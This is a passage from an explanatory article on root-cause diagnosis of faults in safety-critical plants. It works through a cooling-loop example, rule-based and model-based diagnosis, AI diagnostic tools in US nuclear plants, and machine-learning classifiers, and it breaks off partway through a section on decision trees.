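# Root-cause diagnosis by machine learning and decision logic in safety-critical systems

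## What does it mean to name the root cause of a failure?

Root-cause diagnosis means working out which fault in a technical system produced the abnormal behaviour that people or instruments observe. Engineers do this for nuclear reactors, chemical plants, aircraft and cars, sometimes while an alarm is still sounding and sometimes weeks later, by examining the parts. During operation, they often leave part of the work to a diagnostic supervisor, a component that monitors another system and identifies the cause of its abnormal behaviour. Some supervisors apply rules written by engineers. Others compare the system with a mathematical model of its healthy state, or use a classifier, a program trained on labelled examples to match patterns of readings to faults.

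Identifying the root cause is hard because a fault's effects spread through pipes, wires and especially control loops, so the most abnormal reading may well come from a part that is working properly. A technician who relies on that reading can replace a good valve and leave a faulty pump running.

### Fault, error, failure, symptom

A fault is an abnormal condition in a component, such as wear in a pump, that can lead to a failure. A failure is the event in which a system stops doing its required job. A fault can exist for months before it causes a failure, and many faults never cause one. For example, a standby pump with a seized bearing does no harm until somebody tries to start it. A symptom is an observable deviation that a fault produces, possibly far from the faulty component.

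Control engineers and computer scientists use the word "error" differently. *Terminology in the Area of Fault Management*, a glossary from the International Federation of Automatic Control (IFAC), reproduces definitions that Isermann and Ballé published in 1997. It defines an error as the gap between a measured or computed value and the true one. A flow meter that shows 10 litres per second when 11 are passing has an error of 1 litre per second. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines an error as any part of a system's state that may lead to a later failure. That definition would cover both the wrong reading and the reduced pressure behind a worn pump.

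IFAC reserves "failure" for a permanent interruption and calls an intermittent one a "malfunction", while Avižienis and colleagues use "failure" for any event in which the delivered service departs from correct service. The broader sense suits diagnosis better, since a pump that cuts out for ten seconds every hour needs a diagnosis as much as one that has stopped for good. For "error", however, the narrow measurement sense causes less confusion when a sensor may be at fault.

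Diagnosis has several stages. Fault detection establishes that something is wrong, and fault isolation establishes which component or fault type is responsible. IFAC adds fault identification, which determines how large the fault is and how it changes over time.

### A cooling loop with three candidate faults

In a small cooling loop, a pump drives water through a filter, a control valve and a flow meter to a heat exchanger, where the water takes up heat from equipment. A controller reads the flow meter and holds the measured flow constant by opening the valve further when the reading drops and closing it a little when the reading rises.

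Any of three faults makes this valve open. A worn pump delivers less pressure, so the controller opens the valve to reduce resistance and keep the flow up. A clogged filter uses up more of the pressure, with the same result. A flow meter that reads low shows a shortfall that doesn't exist, so the controller opens the valve until the reading is back at its target. In all three cases, the measured flow looks normal and the symptom appears in the valve, which is healthy.

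A little arithmetic makes the point exact. In a simple model of the loop, the pressure that the pump supplies equals the pressure lost along the way:

P − aQ² = (f + x + v)Q²

Here Q is the true flow, P is the pressure that the pump produces at zero flow, and a describes how that pressure falls as the flow rises. The resistances of the filter, of the heat exchanger with its pipes, and of the valve are f, x and v. Solving for the valve gives

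v = P/Q² − a − f − x

and a smaller v means a more open valve. A lower P (worn pump), a higher f (clogged filter) and a higher true flow Q behind an unchanged reading (low meter) all push v down. With invented but plausible numbers, P = 363 kPa, a = 0.63, f = 0.40, x = 1.10 and a target of 10 litres per second, the healthy valve settles at v = 1.50. The table gives one size of each fault that moves it to exactly the same new position.

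| Condition | Measured flow (L/s) | True flow (L/s) | Valve resistance v | Pressure supplied by pump (kPa) | Pressure lost in filter (kPa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy loop | 10 | 10 | 1.50 | 300 | 40 |
| Worn pump (P falls to 300) | 10 | 10 | 0.87 | 237 | 40 |
| Clogged filter (f rises to 1.03) | 10 | 10 | 0.87 | 300 | 103 |
| Meter shows 10 when 11 pass | 10 | 11 | 0.87 | 287 | 48 |

An alarm on valve position is enough to detect a fault here, but isolating the fault is harder. Once the loop has settled, the measured flow and the valve position are identical for all three faults, so no method can distinguish them from those two readings alone. The history of the readings may give a hint, since filters tend to clog gradually while a meter can go wrong overnight, but it is not conclusive. The pressures do differ, so gauges on the pump and the filter would help. Engineers call the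 pattern of symptoms that a given fault should produce its fault signature.

None of the three faults in the table has caused a cooling failure yet, because the heat exchanger still gets 10 or 11 litres per second. But the loop has lost margin. Suppose the valve's resistance is 0.50 when fully open. The pump then needs to supply at least 200 kPa at 10 litres per second. Once wear takes it below that, the valve cannot open any further to compensate, and the flow falls. Until then, the controller keeps the flow reading normal, so an alarm on flow alone would come late.

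### The Tennessee Eastman process

The loop is small enough to work out on paper, but researchers who compare diagnostic methods want something closer to a factory. Many use the Tennessee Eastman process, a computer simulation of a chemical plant that Downs and Vogel, two engineers at the Eastman Chemical Company, published in 1993. They modelled it on a real process and disguised the chemistry. Gaseous feeds react to form two liquid products, and the material passes through a reactor, a condenser, a separator, a compressor that recycles unreacted gas, and a stripper that purifies the product. The simulation provides 41 measurements and 12 variables that a controller can adjust, and a researcher can switch on any of 20 preset disturbances, including a change in feed composition, a slow drift in the reaction and a sticking valve. Another disturbance, a jump in the temperature of the reactor's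 cooling water, behaves much like the faults in the small loop. In the control scheme that many tests use, the reactor temperature soon returns to its target, but the flow of cooling water stays higher. Researchers choose the disturbance, so they know the right answer in every run, which they seldom do with a real plant. Many of the "faults" in this literature are disturbances in IFAC's sense, meaning unknown inputs from outside, and involve no broken component.

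### Where the chain stops

So far "cause" has meant the pump, the filter or the meter, but the pump's wear also has a cause. Suppose the plant's managers lengthened the interval between overhauls, and a ring inside the pump that limits leakage from the outlet back to the inlet eroded past its tolerance. The pump's pressure dropped, and the controller opened the valve until it reached its limit. The flow then fell, and the plant shut down because the equipment was overheating.

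How far back people trace the same failure depends on what they intend to do about it. An operator who wants to restore cooling can stop at the pump's loss of pressure, because the remedy is to start the standby pump. The technician who repairs the pump has to trace the failure to the eroded ring, since a new motor would not help. An accident investigator would find both answers inadequate and go on to the overhaul schedule, and perhaps to how the managers approved it, because otherwise the next ring will erode too.

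Laprie's *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems* describes an endless sequence in which a fault becomes active and produces an error, the error propagates until it produces a failure, and that failure causes a fault in the next system. The ring's failure to seal is a fault in the pump, and the pump's failure to deliver is a fault in the loop. Whether an event counts as a fault or a failure therefore depends on where the analyst draws the system's boundary. Avižienis and colleagues similarly divide a system into components, and those into smaller ones, until further structure "cannot be discerned, or is not of interest and can be ignored". They define a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized cause of an error", which makes human judgement part of the definition.

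A usable definition therefore has to include the purpose of the diagnosis. The root cause is the earliest fault or condition in the causal chain that the diagnosis is meant to find, given its purpose and its list of candidates. The list matters as much as the purpose. A supervisor for the cooling loop that can choose only between pump, filter and meter can't identify the overhaul interval as the cause, and that is not a defect. It also can't identify a leaking pipe, which could be a serious omission because the operator would need to know about a leak.

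Under this definition, people choose where to stop on the causal chain, but not which events are on it or which caused which. Wherever they stop, the worn ring caused the valve to open, so "faulty valve" is a wrong answer for the operator, the technician and the investigator alike. The definition does mean that a diagnosis can't be graded until its purpose is stated, since "worn pump" may be all an operator needs but only the start of an inquiry.

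### Advice, automatic response and credit

How much a wrong answer matters depends on what follows from it, and here a diagnostic supervisor can have three quite different roles.

In the first, it advises an operator. The screen shows "filter clogged", perhaps with a probability and some reasons, and a person decides whether to believe it. In the second, its verdict triggers an automatic response: the system switches to the standby pump, or a self-driving car pulls over, with no one in between to notice that the verdict makes no sense. IFAC's glossary has words for roughly this division. Monitoring means recording information and indicating anomalies, while supervision includes taking appropriate action to keep the system running. (A diagnostic supervisor that only gives advice would, in those terms, be doing monitoring.)

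The third, less visible role is in calculating how often a safety system will fail dangerously. Engineers may give credit for diagnostics in this calculation, reasoning that a fault the supervisor catches in time will do no harm. Diagnostic coverage is the share of the dangerous failure rate that automatic diagnostics detect, and a high figure can justify a design with fewer spare components or longer intervals between manual tests. If the figure is too optimistic, there is no immediate sign of the mistake, but the plant runs with less protection than documented.

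Software can take on a new role without any change to its code. A plant might install a software supervisor only to give advice, then drop a manual inspection after two years without incident because staff expect the system to alert them to any problem. The plant is then giving the tool credit for safety, whether or not anyone has done the calculation to support it.

### Current use in nuclear plants

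The owners of American nuclear plants have adopted AI quickly but have been careful about where they use it. According to an *IEEE Spectrum* report quoted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026), vendors have offered AI this year for nearly all of the country's 94 reactors, and the owners of most have accepted.

Most of what they accepted deals with documents. In August, the Californian company Atomic Canyon (2026) made its Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) available across the North American fleet, after a six-month pilot and with three industry bodies as partners. One part of NIVA answers plain-language questions from material such as regulatory guides and technical reports (World Nuclear News, *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet*), and another searches the industry's records of past events. The company's founder told Axios,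 in *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026), that the aim is to help workers do more, not to replace them. Atomic Canyon is still developing a troubleshooting function, the part closest to diagnosis, and hopes to pilot it later this year.

Other tools process condition reports, in which plant staff log whatever they find wrong. The problems range from broken office chairs to broken piping, and experienced people spend tens of hours sorting the reports, according to Reuters Events' *AI gains ground in nuclear industry* (2024). The reports are useful material for root-cause work, but sorting them does not identify the cause of a failure. It is also not yet clear how much plants benefit. ScottMadden, a consultancy, has tracked more than 60 AI deployments across the US nuclear fleet and finds that roughly 60% are in active use with no quantified operating benefit.

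*IEEE Spectrum* stresses that the language models behind NIVA and the products of a rival vendor, Nuclearn, give their output to humans and "don't go anywhere near power plant operations". But Nuclearn also sells something much closer to a diagnostic supervisor. In July Nuclearn (2026) launched Equipment AI, which combines live sensor data with work orders, operator logs and design documents to help staff diagnose equipment problems and handle alarms in real time. The company says the product is already live at several plants, with "significant improvements" in alarm response and speed of diagnosis. It gives no figures for either, and speed doesn't show how often the diagnosis is right. The two accounts are compatible if "operations" means control of the plant, because, as Nuclearn describes the product, it gives engineers information and they make the decision.

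Argonne National Laboratory has tested a diagnostic tool on physical equipment at a facility for trying out components of sodium-cooled reactors. Enlit's *New AI tool could change how nuclear plant workers solve problems* reports the engineers' claim that the tool diagnosed a faulty sensor and explained the problem to the operators, who can also question it through a language model. A faulty sensor is a legitimate diagnosis, as the flow meter in the cooling loop shows. The article treats the result as a demonstration that the system can be trusted in complex plants, but one sensor at a test facility is weak evidence for that.

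Regulators have begun to prepare for AI in nuclear plants. *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (Nuclear News, April 2026) describes a project in which the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency brought experts together to examine AI for real-time plant monitoring. The experts developed a use case and worked through a mock version of the submission an operator might have to make for it. The safety part of such a submission is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment.

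## How do rules and system models find a cause?

Engineers diagnosed plant faults with decision logic long before they had machine learning. Decision logic consists of explicit rules, tables, trees or logical models that engineers write to map observations to causes or responses. It can be as simple as one alarm limit or as detailed as a set of equations for the whole plant. Simple logic is easy to build and check, but it mostly just detects faults. To isolate a fault, engineers have to build some knowledge of how the plant works into the logic.

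### Alarm rules and cause-and-effect tables

An alarm rule for the cooling loop might sound a buzzer when the valve has been more than 80% open for five minutes. The buzzer sounds the same whether the cause is a worn pump, a clogged filter or a meter that reads low.

A cause-and-effect table lists conditions down the side and responses across the top, and a mark in a cell links the two. One row for the loop could be "pump pressure below 290 kPa", with a mark under "start the standby pump". Engineers can check such a table exhaustively, since three readings that can each be low, normal or high give only 27 combinations. But the word "cause" is misleading, because here it means whatever triggers the response, and low pump pressure is only a symptom. The low-reading meter in the earlier example also lowers the pump pressure, to 287 kPa. The standby pump then starts and settles at the same 287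 kPa, without fixing the problem.

### Fault trees and expert systems

A fault tree starts from a failure and works down to the faults that could produce it. Engineers usually draw one during design to find weak points, but a technician can also use it after a failure. For the loop, with a standby pump added, the top of the tree might be "too little water reaches the heat exchanger". An OR gate below it means that any one of three branches is enough: the pumps supply too little pressure, the filter blocks the flow, or the valve is too far closed. The pump branch ends in an AND gate, because the running pump has to fail and the standby pump has to fail to start. A flow meter that reads high goes under the valve branch, because the controller would respond by throttling a correct flow.

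The technician reads the fault tree from the top and discards each branch that the evidence contradicts. Adequate pump pressure rules out the pumps, and a normal pressure drop across the filter rules out the filter. That leaves the valve, and the technician can then investigate why it closed. *Survey on Models and Techniques for Root-Cause Analysis* (Solé, Muntés-Mulero and colleagues, 2017) classifies fault trees as deterministic models, which cannot represent uncertain facts or inferences. But an engineer who has probabilities for the faults can convert the tree into a Bayesian network, a graph for combining probabilities, and use it to rank the remaining branches by likelihood.

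A fault tree covers only the causes of the failure at its top. Here that failure is too little water reaching the heat exchanger, so the tree leaves out the low-reading meter, which sends too much. A supervisor that relied on this tree alone could never identify the meter as the cause, even though it is one of the three faults that open the valve.

Expert systems reason from symptoms to likely causes, using rules of thumb that engineers collect from experienced people. *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (Reiter, 1987) gives the typical form of these rules: when a system behaves in a certain way, certain components have failed in 90% of cases. It cites MYCIN, an early medical program, as an example. A rule for the loop might be "if the valve has opened slowly over several weeks, suspect the filter". This rule is useful because it uses timing, which the equations for the settled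 loop leave out.

Operators can look up which rules an expert system applied, but not why a rule holds, because the rule is based only on past experience. If a plant fits a finer filter that clogs in two days, a rule based on the old filter becomes wrong, but operators can't see this from the list of applied rules. Solé and colleagues write that models built by hand by experts are usually very accurate, but that extracting the experts' knowledge is slow and complex, which may make such models impractical for systems that change quickly.

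### Signatures and residuals

A signature matrix turns knowledge of the plant's physics into a lookup table, with a row for each fault and a column for each symptom. Suppose the loop has gauges for the pump pressure and for the temperature of the water leaving the heat exchanger. Water enters the exchanger at 20°C and a healthy exchanger adds a steady 420 kW of heat, so the water leaves at 30.0°C when the flow is 10 litres per second and at 29.1°C when it is 11. A worn pump or a clogged filter doesn't change this temperature, because the controller keeps the true flow at 10. A meter that reads low makes the controller raise the true flow, so the water leaves cooler.

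| Fault | Valve | Pump pressure | Water temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worn pump | Further open | Low | Normal |
| Low-reading meter | Further open | Low | Low |
| Clogged filter | Further open | Normal | Normal |

The supervisor diagnoses a fault by finding the row that matches the readings. Without the temperature gauge, the worn pump and the low-reading meter have the same signature because in both cases the valve is further open and the pump pressure is low. The supervisor can then only report both as possible causes. It can still identify the clogged filter, which leaves the pump pressure normal.

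A fault is isolable from another if some possible set of readings fits the first but not the second. In this table, the worn pump and the low-reading meter are isolable from each other only if the loop has the temperature gauge, and engineers can work that out from the table before they buy one. For systems that change over time, they can run a similar check on a model, which Marco Bozzano describes in *Fusing Causality, Reasoning, and Learning for Fault Management and Diagnosis*, a seminar report by Cimatti, Pill and Diedrich (2024). The engineers look for a faulty run and a healthy run that produce the same observations. If the model allows no such pair, the instruments can reveal the fault.

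"Low" and "normal" are crude labels, partly because the normal pump pressure itself depends on the flow. Control engineers therefore often work with residuals, the differences between measurements and what a model of the healthy system predicts. As *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Diagnosis of Industrial Systems* (2025) explains, they design each residual to respond to particular faults and ignore others, so that the pattern of alarms narrows down the candidates. Three relations supply residuals for the loop, where Q is now the flow that the meter shows:

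- The hydraulic balance compares the pump pressure with the pressure that the filter, exchanger and valve should use up, (f + x + v)Q².
- The pump curve compares the pump pressure with what a healthy pump should supply, 363 − 0.63Q².
- The heat balance compares the rise in water temperature with what a healthy exchanger should produce, 100/Q.

With the same fault sizes as before, the residuals come out as follows.

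| Fault | Hydraulic balance (kPa) | Pump curve (kPa) | Heat balance (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worn pump | 0 | −63 | 0 |
| Low-reading meter | +50 | −13 | −0.9 |
| Clogged filter | +63 | 0 | 0 |

With the numbers, a supervisor could tell a worn pump from a low-reading meter even without the temperature gauge, because the hydraulic balance still holds when the pump is worn but not when the meter reads low. The verbal labels don't show this difference. The supervisor would need an accurate figure for the valve's resistance at every opening, because without one a discrepancy of 50 kPa would mean little.

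### Diagnosis from a model of the healthy system

A signature matrix contains only faults whose patterns engineers have worked out in advance. Reiter's method and the one in *Diagnosing Multiple Faults* (de Kleer and Williams, 1987) don't need these patterns. They need only a description of how healthy components behave and how they connect. This is called consistency-based diagnosis.

Reiter starts from a system description SD, a list of components and a set of observations OBS. Statements about a component's normal behaviour apply only if that component is not abnormal, which he writes as ¬AB. In the loop, for example, the pump pressure equals 363 − 0.63Q² if neither the pump nor the meter is abnormal. The method first assumes that every component is healthy. If that assumption contradicts the readings, at least one component must be faulty, and the next step is to find which components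 can no longer be assumed healthy.

A conflict set is a set of components that cannot all be healthy, given the observations. Formally, C is a conflict set if

SD ∪ OBS ∪ {¬AB(c) : c ∈ C}

is inconsistent. A hitting set contains at least one member of every conflict set, and it is minimal if it has no member to spare. Reiter proves that the diagnoses are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the conflict sets. The idea behind the theorem is that every conflict set contains at least one faulty component, so a diagnosis has to include a component from each.

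The word "minimal" matters because blaming every component would always remove the contradiction. *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations* (2026) gives the example of an AND gate that feeds an OR gate. Declaring both gates abnormal restores consistency, but so does declaring only the OR gate abnormal, which takes fewer assumptions and gives a more focused answer.

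To apply the method to the loop, assume that the controller and all gauges except the flow meter are healthy, and that nothing obstructs the water inside the heat exchanger. Each relation then depends on a few components, and when the relation fails, those components form a conflict set:

- hydraulic balance: {filter, valve, meter}
- pump curve: {pump, meter}
- heat balance: {exchanger, meter}

A low-reading meter violates all three relations. The meter is in every conflict set, so {meter} is a minimal hitting set. Any hitting set without the meter needs the pump, the exchanger, and either the filter or the valve, so the other minimal hitting sets are {filter, pump, exchanger} and {valve, pump, exchanger}. This means that either the meter is faulty or three other components are faulty at once. Reiter notes that people usually judge single faults more likely because they expect components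 to fail independently. If each component independently has a 1% chance of being faulty, the meter alone is roughly 5,000 times as probable as the two triple faults together. That figure would be far too high if a maintenance crew had just worked on the whole loop, since one careless job can damage several parts.

A clogged filter violates only the hydraulic balance, whose conflict set is {filter, valve, meter}. From this set alone, the meter could be the only faulty part, but the model implies two more conflict sets that the three relations don't show directly. If only the meter were faulty, the true flow would be 10 litres per second according to the pump curve but 11.25 according to the resistances of the filter and valve. This contradiction makes {filter, valve, pump} a conflict set too, and the heat balance yields {filter, valve, exchanger} in the same way. The minimal hitting sets are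 now {filter}, {valve} and {meter, pump, exchanger}.

If there is only one fault, it is in the filter or the valve. The two resistances enter the equations only as the sum f + v, so debris in the valve changes the existing readings in the same way as debris in the filter. An extra gauge across the filter would show which one is faulty.

A supervisor that monitors only the three residuals does not derive the extra conflict sets. Its designers may instead rule out the meter by assuming that a faulty meter would also have upset the pump curve and the heat balance. De Kleer and Williams avoid this assumption because a faulty component may behave correctly under some conditions.

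De Kleer and Williams demonstrate their program, the General Diagnostic Engine, on a circuit of three multipliers and two adders. Multipliers M1 and M2 feed adder A1, while M2 and M3 feed adder A2. Both adders should output 12, but A1 outputs 10. This wrong output yields the conflict set {A1, M1, M2}. A2's correct output also helps, because a fault in M2 alone would normally have made it wrong too. It yields a second conflict set, {A1, A2, M1, M3}. Four minimal diagnoses remain: A1 alone, M1 alone, M2 with M3, and M2 with A2.

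The program then uses the model and a prior failure probability for each component to recommend the measurement that should, on average, reduce the uncertainty most. In the circuit, that is the signal between M1 and A1, which distinguishes the two single faults. In the loop with the clogged filter, it would be the pressure across the filter.

The number of possible diagnoses grows quickly with the number of components. Five components have 32 combinations of healthy and faulty, and fifty have more than a million billion. Reiter's algorithm builds a tree of conflict sets and returns the smaller diagnoses first, so engineers can stop it after single or double faults. It also computes few conflict sets, such as only two of the twelve that existed for an adder circuit with five gates. No algorithm can test consistency for every description that Reiter's logic allows, but for switching circuits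 and linear electronic circuits the test reduces to solving equations.

### How a valid derivation can give a wrong answer

For the low-reading meter, an operator would see roughly this explanation: a flow of 10 litres per second does not fit the pump pressure of 287 kPa, the valve position or the water temperature, and all three mismatches disappear if the meter is wrong. The operator can check each step against the gauges. The explanation is faithful, meaning that it shows what actually determined the output, because the supervisor computed its diagnosis by these same steps.

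It does not explain why the meter reads low, or by how much. Engineers can extend the method to estimate the size of a fault, but *A More General Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (2023) points out that a finite minimal diagnosis may then not exist, because a sensor's offset or drift rate can take any value on a continuous scale.

More seriously, the diagnosis can be wrong even when every step is valid. De Kleer and Williams write that in troubleshooting the model is presumed correct, and any difference between the model and the machine indicates a broken part. When the model is incomplete, the method attributes the difference to parts that are in the model.

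Suppose a pipe leaks 1 litre per second just after the meter, and pipes are not on the list of components. The exchanger receives only 9 litres per second, the water leaves it at 31.1°C, and the hydraulic balance is off by 21 kPa. No single component on the list explains all of this. The smallest diagnoses pair the exchanger with either the filter or the valve, though all three parts are healthy. A supervisor that assumes a single fault would find no candidates, which is arguably better because it shows the operator that the model is incomplete. The method works much better when a component on the list fails in an unforeseen way. It needs no model of how meters fail, so it can identify a faulty meter whether the reading drifts, sticks or jumps.

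Real readings are noisy, so engineers also have to decide how large a residual must be before it counts. If they set the limits at 15 kPa and 1°C, the low-reading meter no longer triggers the pump curve or the heat balance. Its row in the signature matrix then matches the row for the clogged filter. A supervisor that uses the shortcut also fails, because it clears the meter, the actual cause, when the pump curve and heat balance appear normal. Tighter limits would avoid this mistake but cause more false alarms.

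Controllers can remove symptoms altogether. Suppose a second controller adjusts the flow target to keep the outlet water at 30°C. When the meter reads low, this controller reduces the target until the true flow is back at 10 litres per second. The valve, the pump pressure and the temperature return to their normal values, so the signature matrix shows no fault. Only the flow reading is abnormal, at 9.1 instead of 10, and the matrix has no column for it. The three relations still expose the fault, because they compare the readings with one another rather than with fixed normal values.

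The matrix also assumes a single fault. If the pump is worn and the filter is clogged, the valve opens, the pump pressure is low and the temperature is normal, which is the same signature as a worn pump alone. The technician therefore replaces the pump and leaves the clogged filter. De Kleer and Williams show that in consistency-based diagnosis, the single-fault assumption means keeping only the components that appear in every conflict set. The assumption greatly reduces the computation, but it rules out combinations of faults like this one.

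Finally, decision logic goes out of date. If the plant installs a stronger pump that produces 380 kPa at zero flow, and nobody updates the 363 in the pump curve, the residual is +17 kPa on the first day and the supervisor reports a fault in a new, healthy pump. One wrong constant is easy to fix, but a large system has thousands of constants. In *Data-Driven Diagnosis for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Steude (2025) worked on the life-support system of the Columbus module on the International Space Station. That system records more than a thousand signals and switches between several operating modes, and Steude concludes that writing a logical model of such a system takes considerable effort and expertise.

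### Learned symptoms and logical diagnosis

A neural network can reduce that effort by learning what normal operation looks like, while the logic is kept for finding the cause. Cimatti and colleagues describe a similar split in current research, where learned methods mainly detect symptoms and symbolic reasoning traces them back to root causes. Combined methods are still a minority. *Finding faults* (2021), a study of the literature on industrial systems, found hybrids of various kinds in 14% of papers and in 19% of those on industrial control.

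This approach is attractive for plants because they have plenty of data from normal operation and very little from faults. Steude had detailed error reports and maintenance tickets for the Columbus system, but no suitable fault labels. Even with labels, a classifier would have recognised only the kinds of fault that had already occurred.

The smallest change to the methods above is to replace an equation with a neural network that predicts a healthy reading, and to use the prediction error as the residual. *Isolation and Localization of Unknown Faults Using Neural Network-Based Residuals* (2019) reports a case study in which this worked for unknown faults without training on fault data. The network's inputs must be chosen carefully for the logic to keep working. In the loop, if a network predicts the pump pressure from the measured flow alone, a failed prediction gives the conflict set {pump,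 meter}. A network that receives every reading might predict better, but any component could then cause a failed prediction, so the failure would not help isolate the fault.

Steude works with whole subsystems, partly because maintenance crews often replace a complete unit. His network marks each subsystem as normal or abnormal, and an algorithm then searches a graph of the paths along which faults can spread. It scores each candidate subsystem partly by how many abnormal subsystems that subsystem could have affected and how far away they are. He tested the approach on simulated and real data, including four fault scenarios from the Tennessee Eastman process, and found evidence that it can locate the subsystem responsible. Feedback makes this search harder. In the cooling loop, the meter, the controller and the valve form a circle, so each could have caused the others' symptoms, and the scores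 must distinguish them by something other than which component can affect which.

Ozgunay, Travé-Massuyès and colleagues use Reiter's hitting sets in *An Explainable GNN Framework for Component-Level Anomaly Diagnosis* (2026). Their graph neural network treats the sensors as points in a graph and learns which ones influence which. Abnormal sensors count as symptoms, and the "components" that can be diagnosed as faulty are the influences between sensors. After a fault, they train the network further on the faulty data and rank the diagnoses by how much the network's weight for each influence has changed. They report that the method finds the true faulty components and ranks them highly. But they assume that the sensors work and that faults are strong and persistent. In the cooling loop, the first assumption would rule out the low-reading meter as a cause, and the second might rule out a pump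 that wears slowly. They also acknowledge a dispute over whether these weights faithfully explain a network's output.

*Reconstruction-Based Diagnosis through Gödel-Regularized Virtual Observability* (Niggemann, Ehrhardt and Diedrich, 2026) addresses the problem that many components have no sensor of their own. A neural network trained only on normal data estimates the missing readings and predicts what every reading should be. An actual or estimated value that stays outside the predicted range counts as a symptom, and the component whose symptom appears first is the suspected cause. If two symptoms begin too close together to tell which came first, the method returns both candidates. During training, logical rules based on engineers' knowledge penalise implausible estimates. One such rule is that a stronger pump should not reduce the flow downstream.

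One test used artificial networks of components, with two of each component's six outputs hidden. A harder test had four outputs hidden and added noise, delays, stronger coupling and weak faults. "Value rules" are one part of the full rule set, which also includes rules about directions and delays.

| Test | Rules in training | Faults with true cause among the earliest symptoms | Healthy recordings with a false alarm |
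|---|---|---|---|
| 30 components | None | 99.2% | 13.0% |
| 30 components | Full set | 100.0% | 11.5% |
| 120 components | None | 96.8% | 43.8% |
| 120 components | Full set | 97.7% | 38.5% |
| 30 components, harder test | None | 47.1% | 7.8% |
| 30 components, harder test | Value rules | 65.8% | 6.3% |
| 30 components, harder test | Full set | 59.6% | 7.8% |

In the easier tests, the method almost always finds the cause, with or without rules. But with 120 components, it also raises false alarms on around four in ten healthy recordings, so operators would soon stop paying attention. In the harder test, the value rules raise the success rate by almost 19 percentage points, but this gain is not statistically significant after correction for the study's 90 comparisons. Adding the remaining rules gives a worse result than using the value rules alone.

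The supervisor also does not use the rules after training. An operator who asks why it flagged the pump as the suspected cause can see that the pump's symptom came first, but cannot trace a chain of logic from the rules to that diagnosis. Part of that evidence may be a reading that the network estimated rather than a sensor measurement.

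## How does a trained classifier assign a cause?

Engineers train a supervised classifier on recordings labelled with the fault that was present. A learning program adjusts a model until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible, without needing written rules or equations for the plant. For the cooling loop, the labels might be "worn pump", "clogged filter" and "low-reading meter". The trained classifier assigns one of these labels to any new readings, even if they come from a loop with a leaking pipe, a fault for which it has no label.

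### From sensor window to label

Basora, Bocquet-Nouaille and colleagues (2025), in *Fault detection and diagnosis for the engine electrical system*, describe a full pipeline for the electric motors that move the valves in a space launcher's engine. A simulated motor supplies 14 signals, such as currents, voltages and positions, at 1,000 readings per second. One case passes through four steps:

1. The program cuts out a window of 100 readings per signal, which is a tenth of a second of operation. The next window starts 10 readings later.
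2. An autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it, reduces the window to 16 numbers. It has trained only on healthy runs, so it rebuilds faulty ones badly. The average gap between the actual and rebuilt values gives one residual per signal.
3. A first classifier turns the 16 numbers into a probability that some fault is present. The system reports a fault only when a running total over successive windows passes a limit, so a single odd window does not raise an alarm.
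4. A second classifier turns the 14 residuals into a probability for each of three faults: abnormal inertia, excessive load, or all nine simulated properties of the motor and valve out of range at once. The most probable fault becomes the label.

In the final test, the second classifier had an accuracy of 94%. But it runs only after the detection stage reports a fault, and that stage missed 34% of the faults, so those would get no diagnosis.

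The autoencoder learns its own features, the numbers that summarise a window, but engineers can also choose features by hand. *A Review of Machine Learning for Cavitation Intensity Recognition* (Sha, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how this is done for cavitation, in which vapour bubbles form in a pump or valve and can erode it. Typical features are the variance of a vibration signal, the sharpness of its peaks and its average frequency, and a further step discards those that add little. Designing features by hand takes time and expertise, and features that suit one machine may not suit another. Deep networks, which have many layers, can instead learn features from the raw signal.

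The last layer of a neural network usually produces one raw score per label, and the softmax function converts these scores into probabilities. Li, Atoui and Li (2025), in *Open-Set Fault Diagnosis in Multimode Processes via Fine-Grained Deep Feature Representation*, use the standard formula, where o is a raw score and k is the number of labels:

p(c) = exp(o_c) / [exp(o_1) + … + exp(o_k)]

If the scores for pump, filter and meter are 2, 1 and −1, the probabilities are 70.5%, 26% and 3.5%, and the operator sees "worn pump". The three probabilities always add up to 100%, so a leaking pipe, which is not one of the options, still produces percentages for pump, filter and meter, and one of them may be high.

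### Where the labels come from

In a simulator, researchers set the fault themselves, so the label is certain, but the readings may not contain enough information to identify the fault. Basora and colleagues started with ten fault cases and found that only three were separable, while most of the others overlapped heavily with healthy operation. They continued with those three, so the 94% applies to the faults easiest to tell apart. The simulation also left out borderline cases. Healthy inertia ranged from 90 to 110, and faulty inertia from 50 to 80 or from 120 to 150. A real part that wears slowly would pass through the values in between.

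Laboratories produce real signals by damaging parts on purpose. The most widely used bearing recordings, from Case Western Reserve University, come from bearings in which researchers made small pits by electro-discharge machining, which removes metal with sparks. Natural damage is less regular, and researchers who created a dataset at Paderborn University found that models trained on artificial damage performed poorly on bearings that had worn out in use, according to *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models* (Vieira, Bauler and colleagues, 2025).

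Maintenance records describe real faults, but people don't write them to train classifiers. Löwenmark, Taal and colleagues (2021), in *Technical Language Supervision for Intelligent Fault Diagnosis in Process Industry*, worked with two large industrial companies in northern Sweden, where each analyst reviews around 5,000 alarms a year. At most 20% of these alarms indicate a component fault, and the rest come from signal problems. The analysts' notes and work orders contain useful but noisy information, and matching a note to the right stretch of sensor data is difficult and costly. A work order may also name the part a technician replaced, which may not be the part that failed. If technicians have been replacing healthy valves in loops with worn pumps, a classifier trained on their work orders will learn to diagnose a valve fault when the pump is worn.

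### A decision tree and a deep network

Suppose a detector has already found a fault in the cooling loop, and a learning program builds a decision tree from the residuals of the three faults at the sizes used so far. It might produce this tree:

- If the pump-curve residual is below −38 kPa, the label is "worn pump".
- Otherwise, if the heat-balance residual is below −0.45°C, the label is "low-reading meter".
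- Otherwise, the label is "clogged filter".

Each threshold lies halfway between the training examples on either side of it. The worn pump had a pump-curve residual of −63 kPa and the low-reading meter had −13 kPa, so the program puts the threshold at −38 kPa. The tree labels all its training examples correctly.

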